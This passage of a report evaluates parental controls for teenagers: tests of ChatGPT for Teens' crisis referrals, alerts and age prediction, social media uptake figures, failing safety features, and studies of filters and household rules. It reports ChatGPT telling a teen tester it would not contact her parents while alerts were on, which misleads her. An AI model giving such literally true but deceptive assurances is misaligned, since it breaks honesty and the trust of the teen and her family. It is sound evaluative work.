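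Several protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after the launch. It generally did not give instructions for self-harm or plans for restricting food, though it continued some violent scenes right after refusing to. In conversations about eating disorders on a 13-year-old's account, it refused to help with restriction, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the child to talk to her mother and see a doctor. The girl with the Saturday job would probably get a similar reply if she had a teenage account.

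#### Crisis referrals

The Institute found worse results when it tested whether ChatGPT directs teenagers to outside help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers ran the same prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch.

| What the reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
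|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed about one in four of the cases the psychiatrists had picked. Its replies about suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating all fell below the Institute's 95% threshold.

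The evidence that the teenage version made things worse is weaker. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts out of 201, which could easily be chance. Hotline mentions fell more, by about 20 prompts, with steep drops in some topics. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of replies to the depression prompts before the launch and 3% after, though for substance use the share rose from 4% to 58%. But the two rounds of testing came one after the other, and the Institute acknowledges that an update to the underlying model could account for any difference. The finding that ChatGPT missed 26% of the prompts after the launch does not depend on that comparison.

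After the launch, ChatGPT's replies also became about half as long but harder to read. On the matched prompts, the average reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, which is difficult for many 13-year-olds. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the crisis prompts contained a question, often about whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards, 13% did.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its own larger-scale data showed ChatGPT displaying hotline resources to under-18s more often during the period. Both findings can be true, because ChatGPT can display more hotlines when more teenagers are in distress or when it offers help that nobody needs. The Institute's testers saw some unneeded help, as ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD that the Institute's experts thought needed none. The share of real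 crises in which a teenager got a referral would be a more useful figure, and OpenAI is much better placed to estimate it than any outside tester.

#### Parental alerts

The most worrying result for parents is that no parent account received an alert when the Institute's testers posed as teenagers in crisis. The testers set up more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, linked each one to a parent's account and left the settings on their defaults. Of the four teenagers they played, one was suicidal, another was harming herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, or up to an hour for two of the characters, and the testers were explicit from the first few exchanges.

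The testers received four alerts on two other accounts, both registered to 13-year-olds, over weeks of testing with the full set of prompts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and two came after it, within an hour of testing on the topics concerned. These counts cannot be used to calculate a miss rate, because OpenAI does not aim to send an alert for every worrying message. The two alerts after the launch did not give the time of the conversation, and ChatGPT sent no repeat alerts as the testers kept raising the same subjects. A parent who acted on an alert and heard nothing more might reasonably assume that the trouble had passed.

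The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a single conversation is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time may be no better protected than a new user.

OpenAI gave a different explanation, telling the Institute that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before notifications can go out. It told Fried that much of the testing had taken place before linking was complete. It has since mentioned the delay on its help page. The Institute checked its records, found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation.

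The dispute depends on how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark without an alert, a number the Institute's write-up omits. If there were five, and OpenAI's system sent an alert in 80% of such conversations, all five would go without one by chance about three times in 10,000. At a rate of 30%, that would happen about one time in six. So even a handful of properly linked accounts without alerts would be strong evidence against a reliable alert, though not against one that works some of the time.

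The theory about account history is more doubtful. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations behind them, but they were also paid accounts and had presumably been linked for much longer than the free accounts that produced none. Testers could separate these explanations with little effort by linking new free accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations.

The delay matters to some families even if OpenAI is right about it. Parents often look for controls because something frightened them that day, and a father who linked the accounts at 9 p.m. might have no protection until midnight. By comparison, when the Institute's testers made similar disclosures to mental-health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes.

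In one conversation on a linked account, ChatGPT also told a tester playing a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although notifications were on. This may be literally true, since OpenAI's staff and systems send the messages, but a teenager would take it as a promise that her parents would not be told. If her mother received an email, the teenager would have good reason not to confide in the chatbot again, or perhaps in her mother.

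#### Age prediction, study time and quiet hours

To test age prediction, the Institute registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and had testers behave like young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats on middle-school homework, puberty and needing lifts from parents. Some testers said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but no account moved into the teenage version.

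OpenAI told Fried that the software deliberately relies on several signals and may take up to two weeks to predict a user's age. In the meantime, the user gets added protections that are weaker than those in ChatGPT for Teens. There are sensible reasons not to act on a single sentence that suggests a user is a child, since an adult may be writing a story or a teacher preparing a worksheet. The seven-day test shows that a 13-year-old who gives a false birth date can spend at least a week without the full protections, but it was too short to show that the system would never have detected the child's age. A parent who saw ChatGPT address the child as a 13-year-old might well assume the full protections were on.

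The test results for Study Hours mostly reflect a disagreement about what the feature is for. When a parent had set Study Hours, testers could leave Study mode from within the chat, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment they gave it. OpenAI confirmed that it designed the feature to let students leave, because it had consulted education experts and teenagers and wanted something more flexible than a lock. Its help page accurately describes the feature as a choice of how new chats start, but a parent who knows only the name might expect more. The homework reminder also had little effect. In 80 tests with Study mode off, the reminder appeared 91% of the time, and ChatGPT did the assignment every time, up from about 80% before the launch.

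Quiet hours were harder to get around because the app shuts down for the period the parent has chosen, though the testers still found one way to do it. Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts.

### Tests of the earlier version

Two evaluations from late 2025 covered ChatGPT before its teenage version existed. In October, Common Sense Media (2025) rated it High Risk and recommended that teenagers not use it for mental health advice. In November, the Family Online Safety Institute tested the original parental controls with a simulated teenage account. It found weaknesses in age assurance, delays before controls took effect, exposure to risky content, and problems with in-chat purchases, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

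That evaluation doesn't establish how the current product performs. One of its findings still seems relevant, since OpenAI warns on its help page that some changes parents make may not take effect immediately and may apply only to new conversations. OpenAI joined the Family Online Safety Institute in 2026, so a future evaluation by that group would also be by an organization with a tie to the company.

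OpenAI announced the teenage version of ChatGPT in August. Before trusting it, outsiders would need to know how many families had linked accounts, how long notifications took and how often the system failed to send one that it should have, Torney and Radesky of Common Sense Media wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. The October test partly answered the questions about speed and missed alerts, using a small number of accounts. Only OpenAI can say how many families have linked accounts.

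### What parents want to see and change

Most of these controls reflect what companies think parents need. Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 to ask what they need.

Before the interviews, the researchers used a language model to generate 160 fictional exchanges between children and a chatbot, then cut them by hand to 66. Four other parents rated how realistic and how worrying each one was. The researchers kept those that seemed realistic and got differing ratings for worry, then dropped three more, which left 12. In one, a child asks how to open a door without a key, in another how to get only perfect scores, and in a third the child tells the chatbot "I love you." Each parent interviewed worked through as many as they could in a 45-minute session, explaining what bothered them, how they would change the reply and whether they would want to know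 about the exchange.

The parents worried about the child's question at least as much as the chatbot's answer. Twenty of the 24 said that a prompt could show harmful intentions, and several reacted to that more strongly than to anything in the reply. Thirteen complained that the chatbot had missed what lay behind the question, a problem that filters that block topics don't address. In the locked-door case, one parent thought a flat refusal looked broken, because there could be an innocent reason for asking.

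When the parents described better replies, 19 wanted the chatbot to correct the child's understanding, mainly by explaining what was wrong with the request or what the risks were. Seventeen wanted it to ask what the child meant or offer emotional support, and 16 wanted it to send the child to a parent or another source of help. ChatGPT for Teens seems to be good at sending children to others for help, judging by the rise in replies that mention a trusted adult. But it asked questions less often, at least in the crisis conversations that the Youth AI Safety Institute tested.

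Most of the parents preferred getting an alert when something worrying came up to supervising every conversation. They wanted alerts in real time, for instance by text message, while others asked for summaries or full transcripts. OpenAI's system works roughly the way most of them wanted, but it messages parents only about serious danger, and these parents also worried about lesser problems such as cruelty to classmates and getting around school rules. Covering those would mean far more frequent alerts, and the interviews can't show how many alerts parents would read before they began to ignore them.

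The sample is small and probably more at ease with AI than most families. Ten parents were recruited through flyers on and around a university campus and 14 through an online research platform, and two-thirds used chatbots regularly. The researchers chose exchanges that divided opinion, so the interviews are weak evidence of how often ordinary chats would worry parents. Each exchange was also a single question and reply, so parents did not see patterns develop over time. The girl's questions about food, for example, might look harmless one at a time but alarming over a month. The researchers did not interview children, so the study does not include teenagers' views on which of these alerts would be fair.

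## How many parents use the controls they are given, and do the tools function?

Most parents say they use some kind of parental control, but on the few platforms that have disclosed figures, very few teenagers have an account linked to a parent's. The figures come from social media, phones and games, since no chatbot company appears to have published any. The tools also work less often than their makers claim.

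### What the platforms have counted

Linked accounts on social media are the closest older equivalent of ChatGPT's parental controls. After a hearing in January 2024, American senators asked several companies in writing how many under-18s had linked with a parent. Snap's *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (2024) reports that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's Family Center and about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts. It also reports about 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide in 2023, so about 0.67% of them, or one in 150, had linked accounts. The share of all teenage accounts must be lower, because the 60 million counts only teenagers who open the app on an average day.

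Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, launched its own Family Center in summer 2023. In its *Questions for the Record* (2024), Discord reported that 15,000 parents were connected to 15,500 under-18s on 2 February 2024. It declined to publish its number of teenage users, but reported that about 278,000 American under-18s changed a default privacy setting in 2023. Discord therefore had at least that many teenage users, which puts a rough ceiling of 6% on the share linked to a parent. The actual share was probably far lower, since most teenagers never change their settings.

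Meta (2024) gave the senators no count, answering instead that over 90% of the American parents and teenagers who used supervision on Instagram or Facebook still used it 30 days later. That figure covers only families who had already turned supervision on, so it doesn't show how many did. Fewer than 10% of teenage Instagram accounts had supervision enabled at the end of 2022, according to the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a briefing paper that cites the Washington Post. When Meta announced in May 2026 that American enrolment had more than doubled in a year, it again gave no base figure.

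Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in August 2026 in a lawsuit brought by American states that he could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teenage accounts with parental controls on, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*. A 2024 California law would have made platforms publish the number of minors who use them each year, which would have provided a denominator for such a share, but a court had blocked that provision by March 2026.

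### What parents report

Surveys give much higher figures. In June 2023 the British charity Internet Matters surveyed 2,000 parents of children aged 4 to 16, a sample chosen to represent the UK. It found that 93% knew of at least one type of parental control and 81% used at least one. The Family Online Safety Institute's 2025 survey of American families with children aged 10 to 17 found that 47% of parents used controls on smartphones.

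| Group | Date | What was counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat's daily users aged 13 to 17, worldwide | 2023 to early 2024 | Account linked to a parent's | 0.67% | Snap |
| Teenage Instagram accounts | End of 2022 | Supervision enabled | Under 10% | California State Assembly |
| British parents of 4- to 16-year-olds | June 2023 | Use of social media monitoring tools | 19% | Internet Matters |
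| British parents of 4- to 16-year-olds | June 2023 | Use of broadband controls | 34% | Internet Matters |
| American parents of 10- to 17-year-olds | 2025 | Use of controls on smartphones / computers / game consoles | 47% / 46% / 35% | California State Assembly |

Few parents use monitoring tools partly because many have not heard of them. In the Internet Matters survey, 42% of parents had heard of such tools on social media and 19% used one. If every parent knew about the tools and took them up at the same rate as those who had heard of them, use would rise to about 45%. That estimate is optimistic, because parents who have heard of a tool are likely to be more interested in it than those who have not.

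Parents who don't use the software are not necessarily neglectful, since many supervise in other ways. Pew Research Center (2016) found that 61% of American parents of teenagers had checked which websites their child visited. Tech.co's *Parental Controls Are Rarely Used to Monitor Online Teen Activity* reports that only 39% used parental controls for online activity and 16% used them on the child's phone. These figures are ten years old. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in 2024 that parents' enforcement of their rules seemed to be weakening even as some of their worries grew, perhaps partly out of resignation, according to The Independent.

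### Why surveys run above the platforms' counts

Surveys and platform counts measure different things. A father who set up a broadband filter years ago and forgot about it can truthfully say he uses a parental control, but he won't appear in Snap's figures. Internet Matters asked about seven types of tool, so each parent had seven chances to say yes, and the average parent used 1.7 of them. Snap's count covers teenagers worldwide, while many of the British parents surveyed had children too young for Snapchat.

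These differences probably don't account for the whole gap. Internet Matters gave the Snapchat, TikTok and Instagram tools as its examples of social media monitoring, and the 19% who said they used such a tool is nearly 30 times Snap's share. Some parents may have counted following their child's account or a tool they tried once, and some may have given the answer that sounded responsible.

In Internet Matters surveys, 81% of parents said they used controls at home, but only 508 of 1,000 children aged 9 to 16 said their parents did. Parents use fewer controls as children get older, but 72% of those with a 15- or 16-year-old still reported using one, so the children's ages cannot explain most of the difference. Children may also be unaware of their parents' controls. Researchers at McGill University and the University of Toronto interviewed the same 33 children about games once a year for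 three years, and six did not know that their parents used controls, according to an article republished by Stuff, a South African technology site.

Surveys probably overstate how many families have a working control on the relevant app, and the platforms' counts understate how many parents supervise in some form. For chatbots, the platforms' counts are more useful because safety notifications depend on a linked account.

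### Why parents leave the tools off

Parents who don't use controls most often say they don't need them. Of the British parents who used none, 53% gave this reason, as did 69% of those with 15- and 16-year-olds. Several told Internet Matters that they had a good relationship with their child and understood what the child did online. Some are surely right, but the father of the girl with the Saturday job might well have said the same.

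Setting up the tools also takes a long time. Parent Zone, a British organisation that advises families, timed how long it took to turn on every safety tool on Google search, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube, YouTube Kids and WhatsApp. The average was 79 minutes per platform, or about ten and a half hours for all eight (*Are online safety tools giving us false hope?*, 2025). Facebook and Instagram had 61 tools between them, and 29% of the tools Parent Zone looked at had changed in the previous year, so a careful parent would have to go back and check.

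Ten hours is more than a sensible parent would spend, because few families need every tool or use all eight services. The exercise also predates the page's December 2025 date, since the text describes Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, as a forthcoming bill. Still, the California State Assembly paper cites research showing that American teenagers use about 40 apps, and linking accounts on one has no effect on the others. Meta now lets a parent supervise a teenager on Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its virtual-reality service Horizon with a single invitation, which should help, but only with Meta's products.

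Some parents lack the skill or patience to set up parental controls. The psychologist Jean Twenge, who writes about teenagers and screens, called setting them up on a Mac "a day-long exercise in frustration", and most parents know less about the subject than she does. Better-off and better-educated parents are more likely to find the tools that work, so other children have less protection. Almost half of American parents in a national survey did not monitor or restrict their teenagers' internet and social media use, according to KRIB's *Many parents keep no tabs on teens’ use of social media*. Rachel Young of the University of Iowa, who worked on the study, said the parents cared but struggled to find strategies they could sustain.

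Parents who expect a fight with their child every evening also have a reason to give up on parental controls. The California State Assembly paper cites a study in which 76% of children's app-store reviews of parental control apps gave one star, and some children compared the apps to stalking. The figure exaggerates children's dislike of the apps, because contented children seldom write reviews.

The controls may also fail to match what a family wants. Nearly half of the parents in the games study used none, and many of them were closely involved in their children's play. They complained that controls did not always work as promised, came without an explanation of how a setting would change the game, and forced yes-or-no choices that did not fit their house rules or their child's maturity. A mother who was happy for her son to talk to school friends during a game, but not to strangers, might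 find only one switch for all voice chat. The California State Assembly paper describes a similar mismatch on social media, where parents worry most about predators, sexual content and bullying, but the most common tools limit time and block websites.

The Family Online Safety Institute attributes low use to parents feeling overwhelmed and recommends that they educate themselves. The games researchers instead blame the design of the tools. Their sample is tiny, and both explanations rely on parents' self-reports. But the Parent Zone timings favour the researchers' explanation, because educating parents would not make a 79-minute task short.

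### What happened when Instagram changed a default

Instagram's reminder to take a break shows how much the use of a tool depends on whether it is on by default. Teenagers set the reminder themselves, but the effort is similar to setting a parental control. In December 2021, the day before he testified to Congress, Instagram head Adam Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. An internal document shown in court in August 2026 put the share of teenagers who used it at 1.8% at one point, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Mosseri agreed that Meta had never disclosed that figure. Both figures can be true because the first covers only teenagers who had set the reminder, so parents could not infer overall use from it. Use of Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, reached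 8.7%.

George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that his team had argued for turning the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers. Managers refused because of the effect on how long and how often people used the app (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). Meta made the reminder a default for all teenage accounts in late 2024, after the states sued. Mosseri said that usage had since improved significantly and that the low early figure was no longer relevant. Meta settled the case for $17 billion and promised further child-safety measures, so the trial ended without a verdict (Scripps News, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*).

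Teenagers seem to keep default settings. Meta told the senators that 99% of those it had placed in the strictest setting for sensitive content were still there a year later. Meta's choice of default therefore determined the setting for nearly all of them, though this doesn't prove that the setting did them any good.

Researchers at the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had shifted from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls (LSE, *New report signals more work needed in child online safety*, 2026).

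### The 2025 test of Instagram's teenage accounts

In September 2025, Fairplay and two other campaign groups, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS, published the first of two large tests of whether the tools work. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, tried Instagram's safety tools on test accounts in March 2025. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group based at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him to verify the results that June and July. They gave a red, yellow or green rating to 47 of the 53 tools that Meta listed.

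Testers found about 30 of 47 Meta safety tools (64%) ineffective. Only about eight (17%) worked as described, and the other nine or so fell in between. Some of the ineffective tools no longer existed, according to The Independent. Testers easily got around the blocks on searches for self-harm content. The filter for bullying messages did not react even to the phrases Meta had used to advertise it, Daily Sabah reported. Quiet Mode worked, as did the feature that requires a linked parent to approve changes to a child's settings.

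Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts. Fairplay was lobbying for the Kids Online Safety Act, an American bill, and Béjar has testified against Meta, his former employer, so neither is neutral. But the university group's check makes the findings more credible, and the bullying filter's failure to catch the examples used to advertise it is hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

### The 2026 test of 86 features

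The second test covered four platforms and used a stricter standard. The Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of New York University and Northeastern, tested 86 features between December 2025 and June 2026 with support from the nonprofit Heat Initiative, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*. The center's staff posed as teenagers and adults on test accounts. A feature passed only if it worked as the company described and a child could realistically find and use it, the team explains in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*.

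Only 35 of the 86 features passed. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives the results for each platform:

| Platform | Features tested | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| YouTube | 22 | 10 | 45% |

The failures in the table add up to 50, but the researchers report a total of 51, so one platform's figure is probably off by one.

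Of the 51 features that failed, nine were missing, meaning the testers could not trigger them. Another 34 were broken, and 12 of those were also hard to find. The last eight worked but were too deep in the settings or too fiddly for an average child, though a parent might still find them. Together with the 35 that passed, that makes 43 of 86 features, or half, that worked once somebody had switched them on.

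Some of the broken features offered partial protection. Laura Edelson, the Northeastern computer scientist who led the work, counted a feature as broken if a teenager could easily get around it, and misspelling a word defeated many filters that relied on lists of blocked terms. Such a filter still stops a nine-year-old who types a blocked term by accident, but it does little to stop a 15-year-old who wants to get past it. TikTok let a test account registered to a teenager search for eating-disorder content, then suggested "how to pretend to eat your food". On Snapchat, adult accounts could find teenagers and message them without restriction.

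Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that the companies largely disputed the findings. TikTok said its own review showed its features working as intended, and offered to help the researchers understand the app. YouTube said that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts reported feeling more confident that their child was in a safer environment. This figure doesn't show whether the tools work.

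The two tests are not fully independent, because researchers from the same two universities worked on both. On Instagram, 17% of tools worked in 2025 and about 31% passed in 2026, but the tests used different lists of tools and different criteria, so these figures do not show that the tools improved.

In both tests, the tools that worked tended to be simple settings that restrict something, such as accounts that start private on Instagram, a version of TikTok for under-13s without comments or messages, and Quiet Mode. Features that had to recognise bullying or self-harm content did badly, and every safeguard against users mistreating one another failed on all four platforms in 2026. Tools against compulsive use were an exception, since only a third passed even though many are simple timers and reminders. The results for ChatGPT were similar, with quiet hours working better than alerts about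 a teenager in crisis.

### Chatbots

There is no public figure for how many families use the parental controls on any AI chatbot, but older platforms suggest a wide range of possible rates. If teenage ChatGPT users had linked parents at Snapchat's rate, one in 150 would have one. At the highest rate Instagram could have reached by the end of 2022, one in ten would.

Parents may use chatbot controls more than they used Snapchat's. Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths have made parents afraid of chatbots, perhaps more than they ever were of disappearing photos, and a family may have only one or two chatbots to supervise. Parents who already supervise a teenager on Instagram can also see topics from Meta AI there without linking anything new, so Meta's chatbot may have more supervised users than ChatGPT. But many parents don't know that their teenager uses a chatbot, and the teenager has to agree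 to the link.

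## Do parental controls and household rules reduce harm?

On average, parental controls seem to do little to reduce how often children run into trouble online, and household rules seem better at cutting screen time than at preventing harm. Both conclusions are tentative because nearly all the research consists of surveys. The findings on parental controls concern families who said they had them switched on, so low uptake can't explain the weak results, though faulty tools might. The studies cover websites, games, phones and social media. There appears to be no published test of whether parental controls on chatbots make children safer.

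### Forty studies of parental controls

The broadest summary is Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone (2023), *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* They searched five research databases in March 2021 for work published since 2010 and found 1,160 unique records. They kept 40 studies that had direct evidence from families about using the tools and described their methods well enough for a reader to judge them. Thirty of the 40 reported outcomes for the children or the family.

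| What the study reported | Number of studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit | 17 | Less exposure to sexual content, less cyberbullying, better management of time |
| No change | 12 | Children got round the tool, or met as many risks as other children |
| Lost opportunities | 6 | Less socialising online, weaker digital skills |
| Harm | 8 | Family conflict, distrust, loss of privacy |

The numbers add up to more than 30 because one study could report several kinds of outcome. The tally of 17 to 12 slightly favors parental controls, but it is not very reliable, because the reviewers counted a survey of thousands and a set of interviews with a few families as one study each, and they accepted each research team's own description of its result. Twenty of the 30 studies were surveys, which are weak evidence that the controls caused anything. Where the studies measured the size of a benefit,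 it was generally small.

Some benefits also had more than one possible cause. Pupils at an Australian school saw much less pornography after the school introduced a parental control app, but the school had also brought in media literacy lessons and tougher penalties. A Spanish survey linked controls to slightly less cyberbullying, and found that ordinary supervision by parents did more.

The reviewers classed only one of the studies as an experiment. It followed adolescent girls who had suffered maltreatment online. Parental control software alone did not reduce their exposure to sexual content, sexual approaches from others or offline meetings, but parents' efforts to teach and enforce safety did. The software was associated with less internet use overall, so it may have reduced time online without reducing these risks.

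Stoilova and colleagues concluded that governments and companies should not rely on parental controls to keep children safe. They found signs that the tools help as part of a wider approach in which parents also talk and negotiate with their children. Their search predates ChatGPT and some linked-account tools on social media, such as Discord's, so it provides little evidence about controls that notify a parent.

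### Home internet filters

Filters that block unsuitable websites are a good test case because they have a single, measurable purpose. Przybylski and Nash, in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), began with 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16 from a 2010 European survey. About 23% of the children in homes without a filter had seen sexual images online in the past year, compared with 16% in homes with one.

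To judge whether that gap mattered, Przybylski and Nash used a measure from medicine, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more to benefit. Between 17 and 77 homes would have to install a filter to prevent one child from seeing a given kind of sexual image, with the highest number for violent pornography. They had decided that a worthwhile filter should need fewer than ten homes. That threshold seems strict for something that costs most families little, and a parent might think a filter worth installing if it protected one child in 17.

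But age probably explains some of the gap. Parents filter the internet more for younger children, who see less of this material anyway. In the survey, 29% of 11-year-olds lived with a filter and 7.5% had seen sexual images, while 15% of 16-year-olds lived with a filter and 35% had seen such images. If filters did nothing and each age group were the same size, this pattern alone would make children in filtered homes about three percentage points less likely to have seen sexual images. Age could therefore account for nearly half of the apparent benefit.

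Przybylski and Nash then ran a stricter test on 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents. They published their hypotheses and method of analysis before collecting any data, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. This time, 39% of teenagers reported having seen sexual material in the previous six months, both in homes with filters and in homes without. Violent pornography had been seen by 14% of those in filtered homes, compared with 7% of the rest. It is hard to see how a filter could cause that, and more likely some parents had turned one on after discovering what their child was watching.

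*Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Przybylski and Nash, looked at unpleasant experiences more generally. It used separate interviews with 515 British children aged 12 to 15 and their parents in 2015. Children in homes with filters were no less likely to report any of seven problems, including seeing something frightening and receiving troubling messages. Only 71 children reported any of the problems, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. One parent in four didn't know whether the home had a filter.

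These results suggest a limit to protective defaults. British broadband companies turn filters on automatically for new customers, and about half the parents in the 2018 study said they used one, a far higher share than has ever linked an account on Snapchat. Yet their teenagers saw just as much of the material as teenagers in homes without filters. High uptake doesn't help much if a tool covers only some of the places where teenagers can see it. A home filter, for example, has no effect on a friend's phone.

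### What Meta's Project MYST found

Meta's own research on supervision, which it never published, points to the same conclusion. In Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends), Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. The questions covered, among other things, how attentive teenagers were to their own social media use, which seems to mean how well they tracked and controlled it.

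According to The Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026), which quotes the court transcript, a study found that parental and household factors had "little association" with teenagers' attentiveness to their social media use. This held whether parents or teenagers reported on the supervision. Teenagers who had experienced more hardship, such as bullying at school or closeness to a problem drinker, were less attentive to their use.

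The study became public through a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026. A 20-year-old known as KGM had sued Meta and YouTube over what she described as a childhood addiction to their apps, and the jury held both companies liable, according to Fortune (2026). Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, described Project MYST to the jury in his opening remarks and read its findings aloud when Instagram's Adam Mosseri testified. A document indicated that Mosseri had approved the study, but he said he remembered only its name. He confirmed that Meta had not published the findings or warned parents and teenagers because of them, The American Bazaar reported. Lanier also told the jury that KGM's mother had tried parental controls but failed to curb her daughter's use, according to Egypt Independent.

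Meta's lawyers replied that the study was narrower than Lanier suggested, because it asked whether teenagers felt they were using social media too much and did not measure addiction. In his testimony, Mosseri similarly distinguished clinical addiction from what he called problematic use, meaning more time on Instagram than a person feels good about. The distinction is fair and weakens Project MYST as evidence about addiction. But it is not a defense of Meta's supervision tools, because time limits are meant to help teenagers who spend more time on an app than they would like.

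The study still deserves some caution, because the public knows it only through the sentences that a plaintiff's lawyer chose to read out, and nobody outside the case can check the questions. A survey also can't prove that supervision has no effect, although the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, treats the result as proof. With about 1,000 families, Meta would probably have detected a correlation of 0.1 or more, so it is unlikely to have missed a strong link by chance. But supervision can help children and still show no correlation with how they are doing.

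### Why surveys can make good rules look useless

When parents tighten the rules in response to trouble, a survey can hide even a real benefit.

Suppose that in 1,000 families with one child each, 200 children are in some kind of trouble online. Parents install controls in 60% of those 200 families and 20% of the other 800, or 280 families in all. The controls end the trouble for a quarter of the 120 troubled children who have them, leaving 90 still in trouble. A survey at this point would find trouble in 32% of the families with controls (90 of 280) and 11% of those without (80 of 720), so the controls would look harmful even though they had helped 30 children. If fewer parents installed controls in response to trouble, the benefit of the controls could offset the effect of those parents' choices, and the survey would find no link. That is one possible explanation for Project MYST's results.

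For example, if the father of the girl with the Saturday job linked his ChatGPT account to hers in the week he found out how little she was eating, a questionnaire that month would record a family with parental controls and a daughter with an eating problem.

The best evidence that parents behave this way comes from a Dutch study. Geurts, Vossen and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices*, surveyed 1,928 pupils aged 10 to 16 three times, a year apart. The pupils reported symptoms of problematic social media use, such as being unable to think of anything else. They also reported their parents' standing rules, such as whether they could take a phone to bed, and how their parents intervened on the spot, such as by telling them to switch the device off. The analysis compared parents' behaviour with what was usual for that family, so permanently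 strict households did not distort the result.

Pupils with more symptoms than expected reported a year later that their parents stepped in more often and set fewer rules. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is large for a study of this kind. Neither more rules nor more intervention predicted any later change in symptoms. The drop in rules is the more surprising result, and Geurts and colleagues suggest that parents lose faith in rules that don't seem to work.

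The study doesn't settle whether rules work. Only 712 of the pupils were still taking part in the third year, and those who left had reported more symptoms. A teenager preoccupied with her phone may also notice her parents' interruptions more than before, even if they interrupt no more often. Surveys a year apart can't detect a benefit that appears and fades within a few weeks, such as better sleep during term.

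### Limits compared with conversation

Researchers who study parental mediation usually distinguish restriction (limits on time or content) from active mediation (talking with the child about what they see and do). Some add a third type, co-use, in which parent and child watch or play together.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found that parents' efforts to manage children's media use have modest effects. *Does parental mediation of media influence child outcomes?* (2016) pooled 57 studies and found small but statistically significant effects overall, though much of its data on media time concerned television. A more recent paper, *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries*, describes two other reviews. The first, of 52 studies with 74,159 participants, found that restricting media reduced screen time more than talking with children did, but that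 talking with them and using media together worked better against risks such as cyberbullying and exposure to sexual content. The second, of 88 studies from 2008 to 2024, concluded that no single approach suits every family.

The first of those findings is plausible, since a timer only limits time. It can't teach a 13-year-old what to do when a stranger asks for a photo, something a parent can at least try to teach by talking it through with her.

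Still, the evidence favouring conversation comes mostly from surveys, and the same bias that makes restriction look worse makes conversation look better. Parents find it easier to have a relaxed talk about the internet with a child who isn't in trouble and gets on with them. In *Associations between parental mediation and adolescents' internet addiction*, closer monitoring went with higher addiction scores (a standardised coefficient of 0.19) and more conversation went with lower ones (−0.21). That pattern could arise because monitoring does harm and conversation does good, or because worried parents monitor more and talk less, with neither having any effect.

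Family relationships may explain a small part of young people's problems with internet use. *The association between parent-child relationship and problematic internet use* (Zhu, Deng and Wan, 2022) pooled 75 studies with 110,601 participants and found that young people who had better relationships with their parents had fewer of these problems. The correlation was −0.18, so the relationship accounts for only about 3% of the variation in problematic use.

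Individual studies disagree more than the pooled figures suggest. *Parental mediation and the use of social networks* brings together some studies that linked stricter limits to less cyberbullying by the child, others that found no difference, and one that linked them to more contact with strangers. Differences in age, country and the definition of a "limit" probably explain some of this disagreement. For example, a family rule against phones at dinner and a ban on Instagram both count as restriction.

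### Two weeks without phones

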